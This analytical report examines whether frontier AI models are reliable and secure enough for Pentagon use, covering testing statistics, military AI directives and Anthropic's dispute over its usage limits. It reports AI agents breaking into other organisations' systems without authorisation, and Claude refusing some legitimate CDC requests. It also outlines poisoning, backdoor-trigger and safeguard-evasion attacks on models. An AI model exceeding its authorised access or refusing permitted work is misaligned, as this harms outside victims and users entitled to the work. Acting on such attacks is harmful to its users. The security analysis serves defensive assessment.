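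Engineers rarely rely on trials alone. They also use evidence about the design and combine safeguards. If two checks each miss one site in 45 and their failures are unrelated, together they will miss about one in 2,000, and testing each check takes only about 135 trials. A human reviewer could be the second check, but Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. A reviewer who approves whatever the model approves adds almost no protection, so the combined miss rate stays near one in 45.

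The trials must also be independent. Suppose a tester writes 60 cases and rewords each one 100 times. If the model always passes or fails all versions of a case together, the 6,000 results contain only 60 pieces of evidence. Sixty passes support the claim that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, but that limit is 100 times higher than the example requires.

The test conditions must also match the conditions of use, since a model that rarely fails on clean reports in English may still fail often on hurried notes in another language. Whelan and Frant (2026), in *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI*, tested three leading models on 13 conflict scenarios to see whether their analysis took account of women. When the prompts named the affected groups, such as displaced women, the models scored 0.65 out of 1 on average. When the prompts used the sparse format of real field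 reports, the same models scored 0.08. Whelan and Frant campaign for the standard they tested, and their scores don't measure how well models identify targets, but they show how far a result can fall when only the wording of the input changes.

In war, unlike in lift engineering, an enemy will look for inputs that make the system fail. Trials based on last year's deceptions may not cover new ones. A new version of the model can also make old test results unreliable, because an update that improves most answers may make a few worse.

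General benchmarks meet almost none of these conditions. Khlaaf and West contrast them with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against requirements for its intended use rather than testing vehicles in general. A model's score on puzzles or exam questions is a poor guide to how well it would choose targets. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of language models in military contexts, uses questions closer to military work, but an assessor would still need to test the complete tool with the people who use it.

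Errors can also build up from one tool to the next, which a benchmark score for one model would not measure. Khlaaf and West cite press investigations which found that Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, although such models have been weak in Arabic. The output could go into other systems that recommended targets. Another program used mobile phone signals to estimate the number of civilians in an area, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children without phones. If three steps are each right 95 per cent of the time, and an error at any step spoils the result, the whole process is right only about 86 per cent of the time.

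### Security weaknesses from commercial models

Even a model that passed every reliability test could have weaknesses that an enemy might exploit. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) examine such weaknesses in commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies train on very large collections of data. Whittaker is from the messaging service Signal. They are particularly concerned with intelligence, surveillance and the selection of targets, which they think policymakers neglected while worrying about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

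An attacker can tamper with a model before the military buys it. Developers take much of their training data from the public web, where an enemy can plant misleading material, a method known as data poisoning. The enemy might also create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a certain trigger. People who rate a model's answers during training could give false ratings. Any of these could leave a fault that ordinary testing would not reveal, because the model would behave normally until it received the trigger.

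After a model is deployed, an attacker can craft inputs that get around its safeguards or cause wrong answers. Other attacks recover training data from the model's outputs, without access to its internal files. These are serious if a developer has trained the model further on military secrets. A classified network makes recovering the data harder because outsiders cannot query the military version. It does less against attacks on safeguards, since an enemy can practise on the related commercial model. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which attacks developed on one model also worked on others.

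Defence buyers normally control such risks through traceability, a record of every component and who made it. A commercial developer may be unable to say where each piece of training data came from or who influenced it. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore suggest that the military may need its own models, built without commercial data or commercial base models. They admit that these would still make mistakes and could still leak data through their answers. Such models might also be less capable, so the military would have to weigh the gain in security against the loss in capability.

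Another concern is that developers train commercial models on personal data, including data that companies collected for advertising. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that an enemy could use such a model to identify or locate people, and that a government could use it to obtain information that would otherwise require a warrant. This concern overlaps with Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance, but a contract with the Pentagon does not address it, because the risk comes from how developers train the models.

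Most of these attacks are well established in research, but *Mind the Gap* does not show that an enemy has used one successfully against a US military system. The security argument is therefore a good reason to demand traceability and testing, but a weaker basis for estimating past damage. It also applies to routine office work. The AI Now Institute has warned that tools for writing code or fixing computer problems can bring risks into defence systems, and officials may examine these tools less carefully because the tasks look harmless.

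### The replies on method

Developers can answer that they wrote their frameworks to prevent disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control, and never meant them to certify weapons or intelligence tools. Model Republic notes that companies had a reasonable claim to lead on those problems because they understood their systems best and regulation could not keep up.

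This defence of the frameworks is fair, but it limits what a customer can conclude from them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that one influential proposal for AI safety cases defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. An air strike that killed 150 civilians by mistake would fall below that threshold, so a developer could follow its framework perfectly and have no evidence about whether such a strike was likely.

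Khlaaf and West also describe the AI safety field as more uniform than it is. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compares focusing only on misuse to checking an aircraft's pilot but not the aircraft. The Center wanted the US government's AI safety institute to examine technical faults as well.

A harder reply to answer is that the older methods do not suit these models. The assurance researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan agree with much of the criticism. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds at it are one part of the argument for its safety. AI developers have tended to finish a model, look for dangerous behaviour and treat its absence as the main evidence of safety. But Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on systems this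 complex and unpredictable, and they mention long-standing doubts about safety integrity levels even for conventional systems.

They think other practices would transfer well. A developer could keep a log of hazards from the start until it retires the model, recording what it did about each one and naming the person who accepted the remaining risk. None of this requires a formula for the whole model's behaviour.

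*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) supports the use of safety cases but describes the methods as early-stage and says that nobody yet knows how to assure future systems with more dangerous capabilities. One response is to develop better methods while using the models. Khlaaf and West would require the models to meet existing standards before they are used, which seems sounder where a mistake could kill people. A tool that summarises maintenance records could reasonably be used with much less evidence than one that proposes targets.

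Taking part might help to produce the missing evidence. Under the contracts that The Intercept obtained, developers could receive briefings on the Pentagon's missions and test data for its own uses. A company that stayed out could not test its model nearly as well on the real task. This is the most direct answer to the claim that participation weakens assurance, because it addresses the lack of context that Khlaaf and West complain about. The answer succeeds only if someone used the information to run a demanding test and was willing to withhold a model that failed it. The released documents show that developers had the opportunity to do this, but not that they did.

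### Comparison with fallible people

Military users have a different objection, that people make deadly mistakes too. Analysts get tired, misread reports and miss things. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) says AI speeds up decisions and frees staff for more complex work. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, refusing to use it could lead to more deaths.

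Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety threshold. They argue that AI systems fail differently from humans and less predictably, so their risks should be treated like those of other safety-critical technology. In their view, safety engineers ask what harm may result when a system attempts its task, regardless of who did the task before. They add that comparisons with human performance have also misled people about self-driving cars.

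The point about different failures is persuasive. If 1,000 analysts and a model each misjudge 1 per cent of reports, their average error rates are equal, but the analysts' mistakes are scattered and a colleague may catch many of them. The model's mistakes may all concern the same dialect or type of vehicle, and every office that uses it will make them on the same day. Errors concentrated in this way could destroy a village or start a war.

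Still, excluding the comparison with human performance altogether goes too far. Someone deciding whether to introduce a tool needs to know what happens without it, and Starr compared nuclear risks with the risks of everyday life. Human performance can be one piece of evidence alongside a limit on the worst outcomes. A decision-support system rarely works alone, so the useful comparison is between a team with the model and the same team without it.

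A 2026 US strike on an Iranian school that killed well over 100 people, most of them girls, illustrates the difficulty. According to War on the Rocks, an algorithm reportedly identified the target, the data was allegedly out of date, and the human reviewers failed to notice. If those reports are right, the error rates of the software and the reviewers, measured separately, would not have predicted the result, but a test of the whole process with some deliberately outdated records might have.

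### Limits that companies choose

Starr's rule is a problem for careful developers even when they refuse work. If engineers should not decide that a system is safe enough for the public, it is unclear whether they should decide that it is too dangerous for the military. Anthropic's two limits are such decisions, made by an unelected company.

Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons is easier to defend on these grounds, because it rests mainly on a judgement about reliability that Anthropic is well placed to make. Similarly, a lift manufacturer can refuse to install its lift in a mine without claiming authority over mining, though the refusal would be more troubling if no other company could make lifts. The harder a developer is to replace, the more its refusal works like a public decision, so the bargaining power that supporters of participation hope for makes this problem worse.

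The limit on mass surveillance involves rights and the balance between citizens and the state, areas where an AI company has no special expertise. Anthropic can still act on its conscience, as any supplier can, but by Starr's standard the lasting decision belongs to a legislature or a court.

This does not settle the dispute in the Pentagon's favour, because an instruction to allow "any lawful use" tells a supplier which uses to permit but sets no limit on how often a system may fail in them. An order from a cabinet secretary is also not the broad deliberation that Khlaaf and West have in mind. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* takes a similar view of the Anthropic dispute, arguing that companies enforce their rules when convenient and governments regulate when it suits them politically. It calls for independent accountability in the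 public interest.

### How careful the careful developers are

The participation argument also depends on companies remaining careful, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it no longer felt "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" when competitors were pressing ahead.

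Khlaaf and West had warned that a race would push developers to accept more risk, and Anthropic loosened a safety commitment and gave competition as the reason. It did not need the agreement of anyone outside the company. In the change's favor, a pause by one company might only hand the lead to others, and the new policy has Anthropic publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. The policy also does not govern whether Claude is reliable enough for a particular military task. The new policy took effect two days before Amodei publicly refused to give up the two limits. Anthropic yielded to pressure from rivals and resisted pressure from a customer in the same week, so a buyer cannot assume that a supplier will always be equally careful.

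In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Khlaaf argued, in comments listed by the AI Now Institute, that ordinary security engineering would have stopped one of these intrusions well before it reached the victim's data. If so, the developers had neglected the established discipline that she and West want them to follow. The companies deserve some credit for disclosing the failures, but it is hard to present companies with this record as natural teachers of safe practice.

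Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have responded to scrutiny of the incidents by arguing for safety standards that industry develops alongside government oversight. Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute sees such proposals as the companies' attempts to write their own rules. The practical difficulty is that the companies have most of the expertise, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) observed while arguing for a separate profession of independent verifiers.

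The military may be better placed than most customers to build up that expertise elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a proposal for the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors of the standards for evaluating frontier AI. If those centres had security clearances and access to the models, they could measure failure rates on military tasks without having a model to sell. Public authorities would still have to decide what failure rate was acceptable.

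## How the Pentagon's own AI rules changed, 2020–2026

The Pentagon had rules for AI in weapons before any frontier developer sold it a model. If developers have since improved military practice, the rules or the testing should have become stricter, and there should be some sign that a developer contributed. The timing of a change is weak evidence of a developer's influence, because the presidency changed in January 2025, a few months before the largest contracts, and the new administration had its own views on military AI.

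### The principles of 2020

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) incorporates them and gives their full text. Under the principles, people must remain responsible for the AI they develop and use, and must take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. Relevant staff must be able to understand and audit a system's methods and data. Users must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

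The remaining principle, reliability, comes closest to safety engineering. It requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested in those uses for as long as it is in service. Khlaaf and West ask for much the same thing. However, the principle sets no acceptable failure rate and makes nobody responsible for stopping a system that falls short.

The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon that Eric Schmidt then chaired. People from the technology industry therefore improved the Pentagon's rules, but they did so as advisers, a role that does not require selling the military a model.

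### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The same phrase appears in the original (Department of Defense, 2012). The Arms Control Association points out that neither version explains what level is appropriate.

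The directive permits both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and does not require a person to approve each target. If an operator picks out a formation of enemy tanks and launches a drone that finds its own way to them, the drone is semi-autonomous, because a person selected that particular group. If the operator instead sends it to attack any tank of a certain model within ten kilometres, the drone is autonomous, because it selects the targets itself.

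Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. But the vagueness has a practical purpose, because a single fixed level of human control would not suit every situation. An officer on a ship under attack from many missiles may have no time to approve each shot, while a raid in a town allows more time and puts more bystanders at risk.

The rules on testing are more demanding. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic trials that give "sufficient confidence" they will work against an enemy who adapts. Later changes to a weapon require further tests. Most new autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them, and a supplier's reputation for safety would not replace any of these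 tests or approvals.

The directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence". It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It contains no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on them, so the Pentagon recognised that somebody in government had to set them.

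The directive also excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and every system that is not a weapon. It therefore does not cover a standalone program that recommends targets to an officer or one that summarises intelligence, which is the gap Rosen pointed out. If engineers built the same targeting software into a weapon, the testing rules would apply, but the weapon would not need senior approval as long as a person still selected the targets.

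Outsiders can see little of how officials apply the directive. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on any particular weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic says the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

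Frontier developers cannot take credit for these protections. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original directive, analysed the revision in *Noteworthy* (2023). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (ASDNews, 2023) quotes an official who called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". According to Breaking Defense, it grew from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits. It set up a working group to support the senior reviews, open only to government employees and serving members of the armed forces. OpenAI still banned military use of its models at the time. Developers can build on the directive, and OpenAI later did so by citing it in its classified contract.

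### The 2024 memorandum and its prohibited uses

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and the White House issued an accompanying framework that listed the ways national security agencies could not use AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights, or to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They also could not remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some of the bans, such as one on unlawfully suppressing free speech, mostly repeated existing law.

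One ban dealt directly with the gap in Directive 3000.09 by making testing a condition for a decision-support system, not just for weapons. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested it for that purpose and assigned trained staff to oversee the estimates. The ban might have applied to an American equivalent of the Israeli program that estimated civilian numbers from phone signals.

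The list lasted less than 20 months. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House said the old memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

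Trump's memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and requires agencies to respect the Constitution and privacy law. It does not repeat the condition on casualty estimates. It also orders a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days. Either could restore some of the lost detail, but the public would not be able to check the annex.

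### More pilots, fewer independent testers

The Pentagon's first organised effort to assess generative AI was Task Force Lima, which its Chief Digital and AI Office ran from August 2023 to December 2024. It reviewed hundreds of possible uses, from office work to war planning. The review helped officials find promising tasks, but identifying a task does not show that a model performs it safely.

The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell replaced Task Force Lima, with about $100 million for pilot projects in areas such as command and control, intelligence and logistics. It was meant to get tools to users quickly. Neither body is known to have published a safety case, or a measured failure rate for a particular military task.

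The same office reported on a more specific exercise in January 2025, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on two tasks in military medicine, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They found over 800 possible faults and biases. Having a tool's intended users test it on work they know is close to what Khlaaf and West want, although a count of faults does not measure how often the models fail.

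In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from about 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In his memorandum, Hegseth described some of its functions as redundant and not required by law, and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

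The armed services carry out most tests themselves, so halving this office did not halve the testing. But Directive 3000.09 relies on the office, now with about half its staff, to oversee standards for testing autonomous weapons, judge whether the major programmes have met them, and set standards for collecting data once the weapons are in use. No frontier developer is known to have asked for the cut or opposed it. The Pentagon announced its awards to the four developers about two months later, so it was expanding its AI purchases after reducing the number of independent testers available to check them.

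The written rules on testing also had weaknesses. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) covers a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that the Pentagon's policies on digital engineering and systems engineering did not set out specific processes for ensuring that testers follow leading practices.

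### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth set out the Pentagon's new approach in an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a system does what people intend.

The memorandum directs the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth ordered the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. Anthropic's two limits conflicted with this policy, and the dispute became public the month after the memorandum.

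An "any lawful use" term is hard to reconcile with the 2020 principle that AI should have well-defined uses, but the two can be compatible if the Pentagon defines and tests each use before it begins. The Pentagon alone is then responsible for defining uses, and the supplier can no longer require those definitions through its usage policy.

Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles are not statutes, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of them, although the memorandum does not mention this.

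The memorandum also orders that the latest models reach military users within 30 days of their public release. By the calculation used for the lift's brake, a tool must pass about 3,000 trials without a failure to show by trials alone that it meets safety integrity level 3. Testers would have to run 100 trials a day for all 30 days, leaving no time to install the model or correct a fault. Software could run some kinds of trial that fast. But if an intelligence officer had to spend half an hour checking the answer in each trial, 100 a day would occupy six or seven officers full time, for one tool and one version of the model.

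### Speed and existing law

The Pentagon has serious reasons for hurrying. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Delay can also lead to deaths. If a new model misreads fewer reports than the old one, soldiers waiting for it remain exposed to the old one's mistakes. Some approvals also repeat work another office has already done.

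The memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 is a reasonable example of this approach. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a service may not repeat a safety review that another has completed for the same system and use, unless a material change creates new risk, a rule that saves time with little loss. Hegseth also asks lawyers to finish weapons reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and tells officials to grant interim approval when tests suggest low or manageable risk. Whether such approval is safe depends on how much testing has been done.

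The other reason is that the law already protects the public. The law of war, the Constitution and privacy statutes apply no matter which company supplies a model, and a company cannot weaken them to win business. In NSPM-11, Trump adds that public trust in the military rests on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". That argument supports the democratic case against letting suppliers decide what the military may do.

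The argument is a weaker reason to drop other safeguards. Many of the specific protections against malfunction, including the directive's testing rules and the reliability principle, are internal policies that officials can change or waive without Congress. If they did, using a poorly tested system might still be lawful in many cases, and an "any lawful use" term would then allow it.

### Orders and doctrine since June 2026

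NSPM-11 contains both stricter and looser elements, and readers have disagreed about which matter more. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), interpreted the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as together showing more caution than the administration had shown earlier.

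The text partly supports Klare. Trump told agencies to adopt AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation within 120 days, by 3 October. He also asked for a plan that would include a range for testing national security AI, if Congress provides the money. These measures could improve practice more than any developer's usage policy, depending on whether the methods set thresholds and whether a failed test stops a deployment.

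The memorandum is stricter with suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their people depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are possible. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, interprets this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

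The memorandum's text is narrower than that reading. It targets a supplier's power to interfere with a system and does not mention usage policies, so a clause that forbids a use but gives the developer no means of stopping it might survive. Filters that a developer runs and updates would be harder to keep, because blocking a request is a way of preventing use. The memorandum therefore puts most pressure on the limits that a developer can enforce.

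Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns that a rapid revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

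Military doctrine has changed in the meantime. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting manual that it did not publish. Bloomberg reviewed the manual, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The manual describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the manual, the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two accounts can both be true, because the official was describing present practice and the passage about AI initiating actions concerns the future.

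The new programme for autonomous weapons will test that assurance. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the project will develop a buying process built around rapid testing and fielding. On 2 December Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

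In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, those leaders promised to choose which systems the military expands based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. This is better than approving weapons on paper, and trials with real units can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. But it is a poor way to find rare failures. If a drone completes 100 missions without attacking the wrong target, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it would attack the wrong target on fewer than about 3 missions in 100.

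One recent rule is stricter. Since September 2026 the Pentagon has required its programmers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety, and teams must record which models and versions they used. These records provide some of the traceability that Khlaaf and colleagues found missing, but they do not show where a model's training data came from.

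### What officials do with the rules

In October 2026 the GAO published a review of how closely AI projects followed the six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon had issued in 2021. From more than 300 AI projects, its auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least initial steps toward following them. But four said that their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment.

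Ten officials are too small a sample to show how common these problems are. Even if the GAO had picked the projects at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in eight to three in four. Some of the ten projects were also at an early stage, when gaps are less worrying.

The Pentagon division that helps teams apply the AI tenets had authority to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts. The GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials surveyed had said that more access to expertise would help them use AI responsibly. Developers could supply some of that expertise, but a division of three people would struggle to check their advice.

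### What the developers changed

For most of these changes, there is no public evidence that a frontier developer proposed them, opposed them or was consulted. The timing of OpenAI's October 2024 statement suggests that the company was following Biden's memorandum closely, but not that it influenced the contents. Officials may have consulted developers in private, and such advice can matter, but without a record of it, outsiders cannot give the developers credit or blame.

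The January 2026 memorandum is different because Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to avoid the constraints in usage policies, which suppliers write. The developers' limits almost certainly provoked that order, so they did affect the Pentagon's rules, but the result was a rule against such limits. Defenders of participation could answer that the Pentagon would be unlikely to have bothered removing conditions that had no effect.

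The January memorandum and NSPM-11 also make suppliers easier to replace. Hegseth told programme managers to use modular designs, so that the military can swap components at the speed of the commercial market. Trump complained that earlier administrations had "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and ordered agencies to quickly bring in advanced models from several companies. In the simple model of bargaining, these orders reduce *s*, the cost of switching, so the military has less reason to accept a condition it dislikes.

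A developer may still influence the officials it works with directly, but the Pentagon has not been well organised to spread what they learn. In a separate review of how federal agencies buy AI, the GAO found that Pentagon officials were not prepared to contribute to a shared repository of lessons, such as useful contract terms on testing, because their policies did not require them to collect any. One contracting office might learn from a careful supplier how to write a good testing clause, and other offices might never hear of it.

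## Anthropic's defence work and the two uses it refused

Anthropic's work for the Pentagon is the fullest test so far of the argument that safety-focused developers improve military practice by taking part in it. The company, known for caution, entered early, became hard to replace, and then had to choose between keeping its conditions and keeping the Pentagon as a customer.

### How Claude reached classified networks

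Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and Amazon in late 2024 made Claude the first large language model publicly known to run inside classified systems, according to Scientific American. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, in March 2025, and Anthropic announced it that June.

The commercial version could refuse requests from agencies that used it. In 2025 it declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result, but government lawyers later repeatedly cited the episode against the company.

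The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency then gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon's July 2025 award was for two years. In August, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic's two limits applied throughout. Anthropic says in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that, to its knowledge, the Pentagon did not object to the limits when it began using Claude Gov.

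Anthropic also told the district court how the Pentagon tests its models, and the government did not rebut the account. Before officials approve a new version of Claude for operations, they and the cloud companies try it on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. This process is closer to testing for a stated use than a general benchmark is, and it leaves the decision with public officials, as Starr would have wanted. However, neither side has published the pass marks or the results. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to Palantir, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that she was not sure the military truly understood the models' limitations.

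### What Claude did in Venezuela and Iran

Unnamed sources revealed Claude's part in the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid in a way that implied that it disapproved because troops had shot people. Anthropic's spokesperson denied this and said the company had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

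The court documents narrow this disagreement but do not resolve it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, complained in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. The district court could not tell from the evidence whether the question was about Claude's ability to do the task, the morality of the operation or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

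Makers of aircraft and medical devices routinely ask how their products performed in use, because that is often when faults first appear. If Anthropic was asking the same kind of question, it was acting as a careful supplier should. The alarm its question caused suggests that a developer may struggle to learn from military use of its products, even when it is the Pentagon's main supplier.

On 28 February, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, US forces used it in their attack on Iran. Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Olson (2026) quotes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*. Two unnamed sources confirmed Claude's use to CBS News in *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran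 war by U.S. military*. A named official, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer Cameron Stanley, discussed replacing the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Claude's use is therefore well established, but most details of what it did are not.

The most specific claims concern the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets. Futurism's *Killer Claude* relays a Washington Post report that Maven has included Claude since 2024. The Post's sources said the system produced precise coordinates for missile strikes and ranked the targets by importance. They were describing Maven as a whole, so Claude may have ranked the targets itself or only summarised reports that another program used to rank them. A safety engineer would ask for different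 evidence about each use.

Michael described a smaller role for AI in a November Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. He said the military relied less on AI to develop targets than on intelligence reports, satellite images and human investigation. He declined to comment on the strike that hit the Iranian girls' school. The strike's planners had used an AI targeting system, but the United States has not released the findings of its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude contributed to the mistake. An official has reason to play down AI's role after such a strike, and unnamed sources may exaggerate it.

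Anthropic could not settle the matter either. Its spokesperson said in February that agencies used Claude in line with the usage policy, but the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it had no direct way to check. A source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use. This limited view also weakens Amodei's statement that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two limits had never held the military back.

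None of the reported uses clearly broke those limits. The limits did not cover decision-support systems, and Claude was part of one if an officer approved each target, even with only seconds to review it. So the known use that posed the most obvious danger to civilians went ahead on terms Anthropic had accepted.

### The reasons for the two limits

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

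Amodei objects to domestic surveillance mainly because he thinks the law has fallen behind the technology. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, but together the records can show where someone sleeps, worships and sees a doctor.

The work of combining these records used to give people some protection. If an analyst needed an hour to compile one profile (an invented figure), profiling about 260 million American adults would take 130,000 analysts a year of work, at 2,000 hours each. A model that does the same job in seconds removes this obstacle without any change in the law. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a fault in the model rather than the law.

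Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons is based on reliability, since a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. In an email to Michael on 15 January 2026, Amodei wrote that the proposed safeguards came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. His public statement added that such weapons need proper oversight because they lack the critical judgement of trained soldiers.

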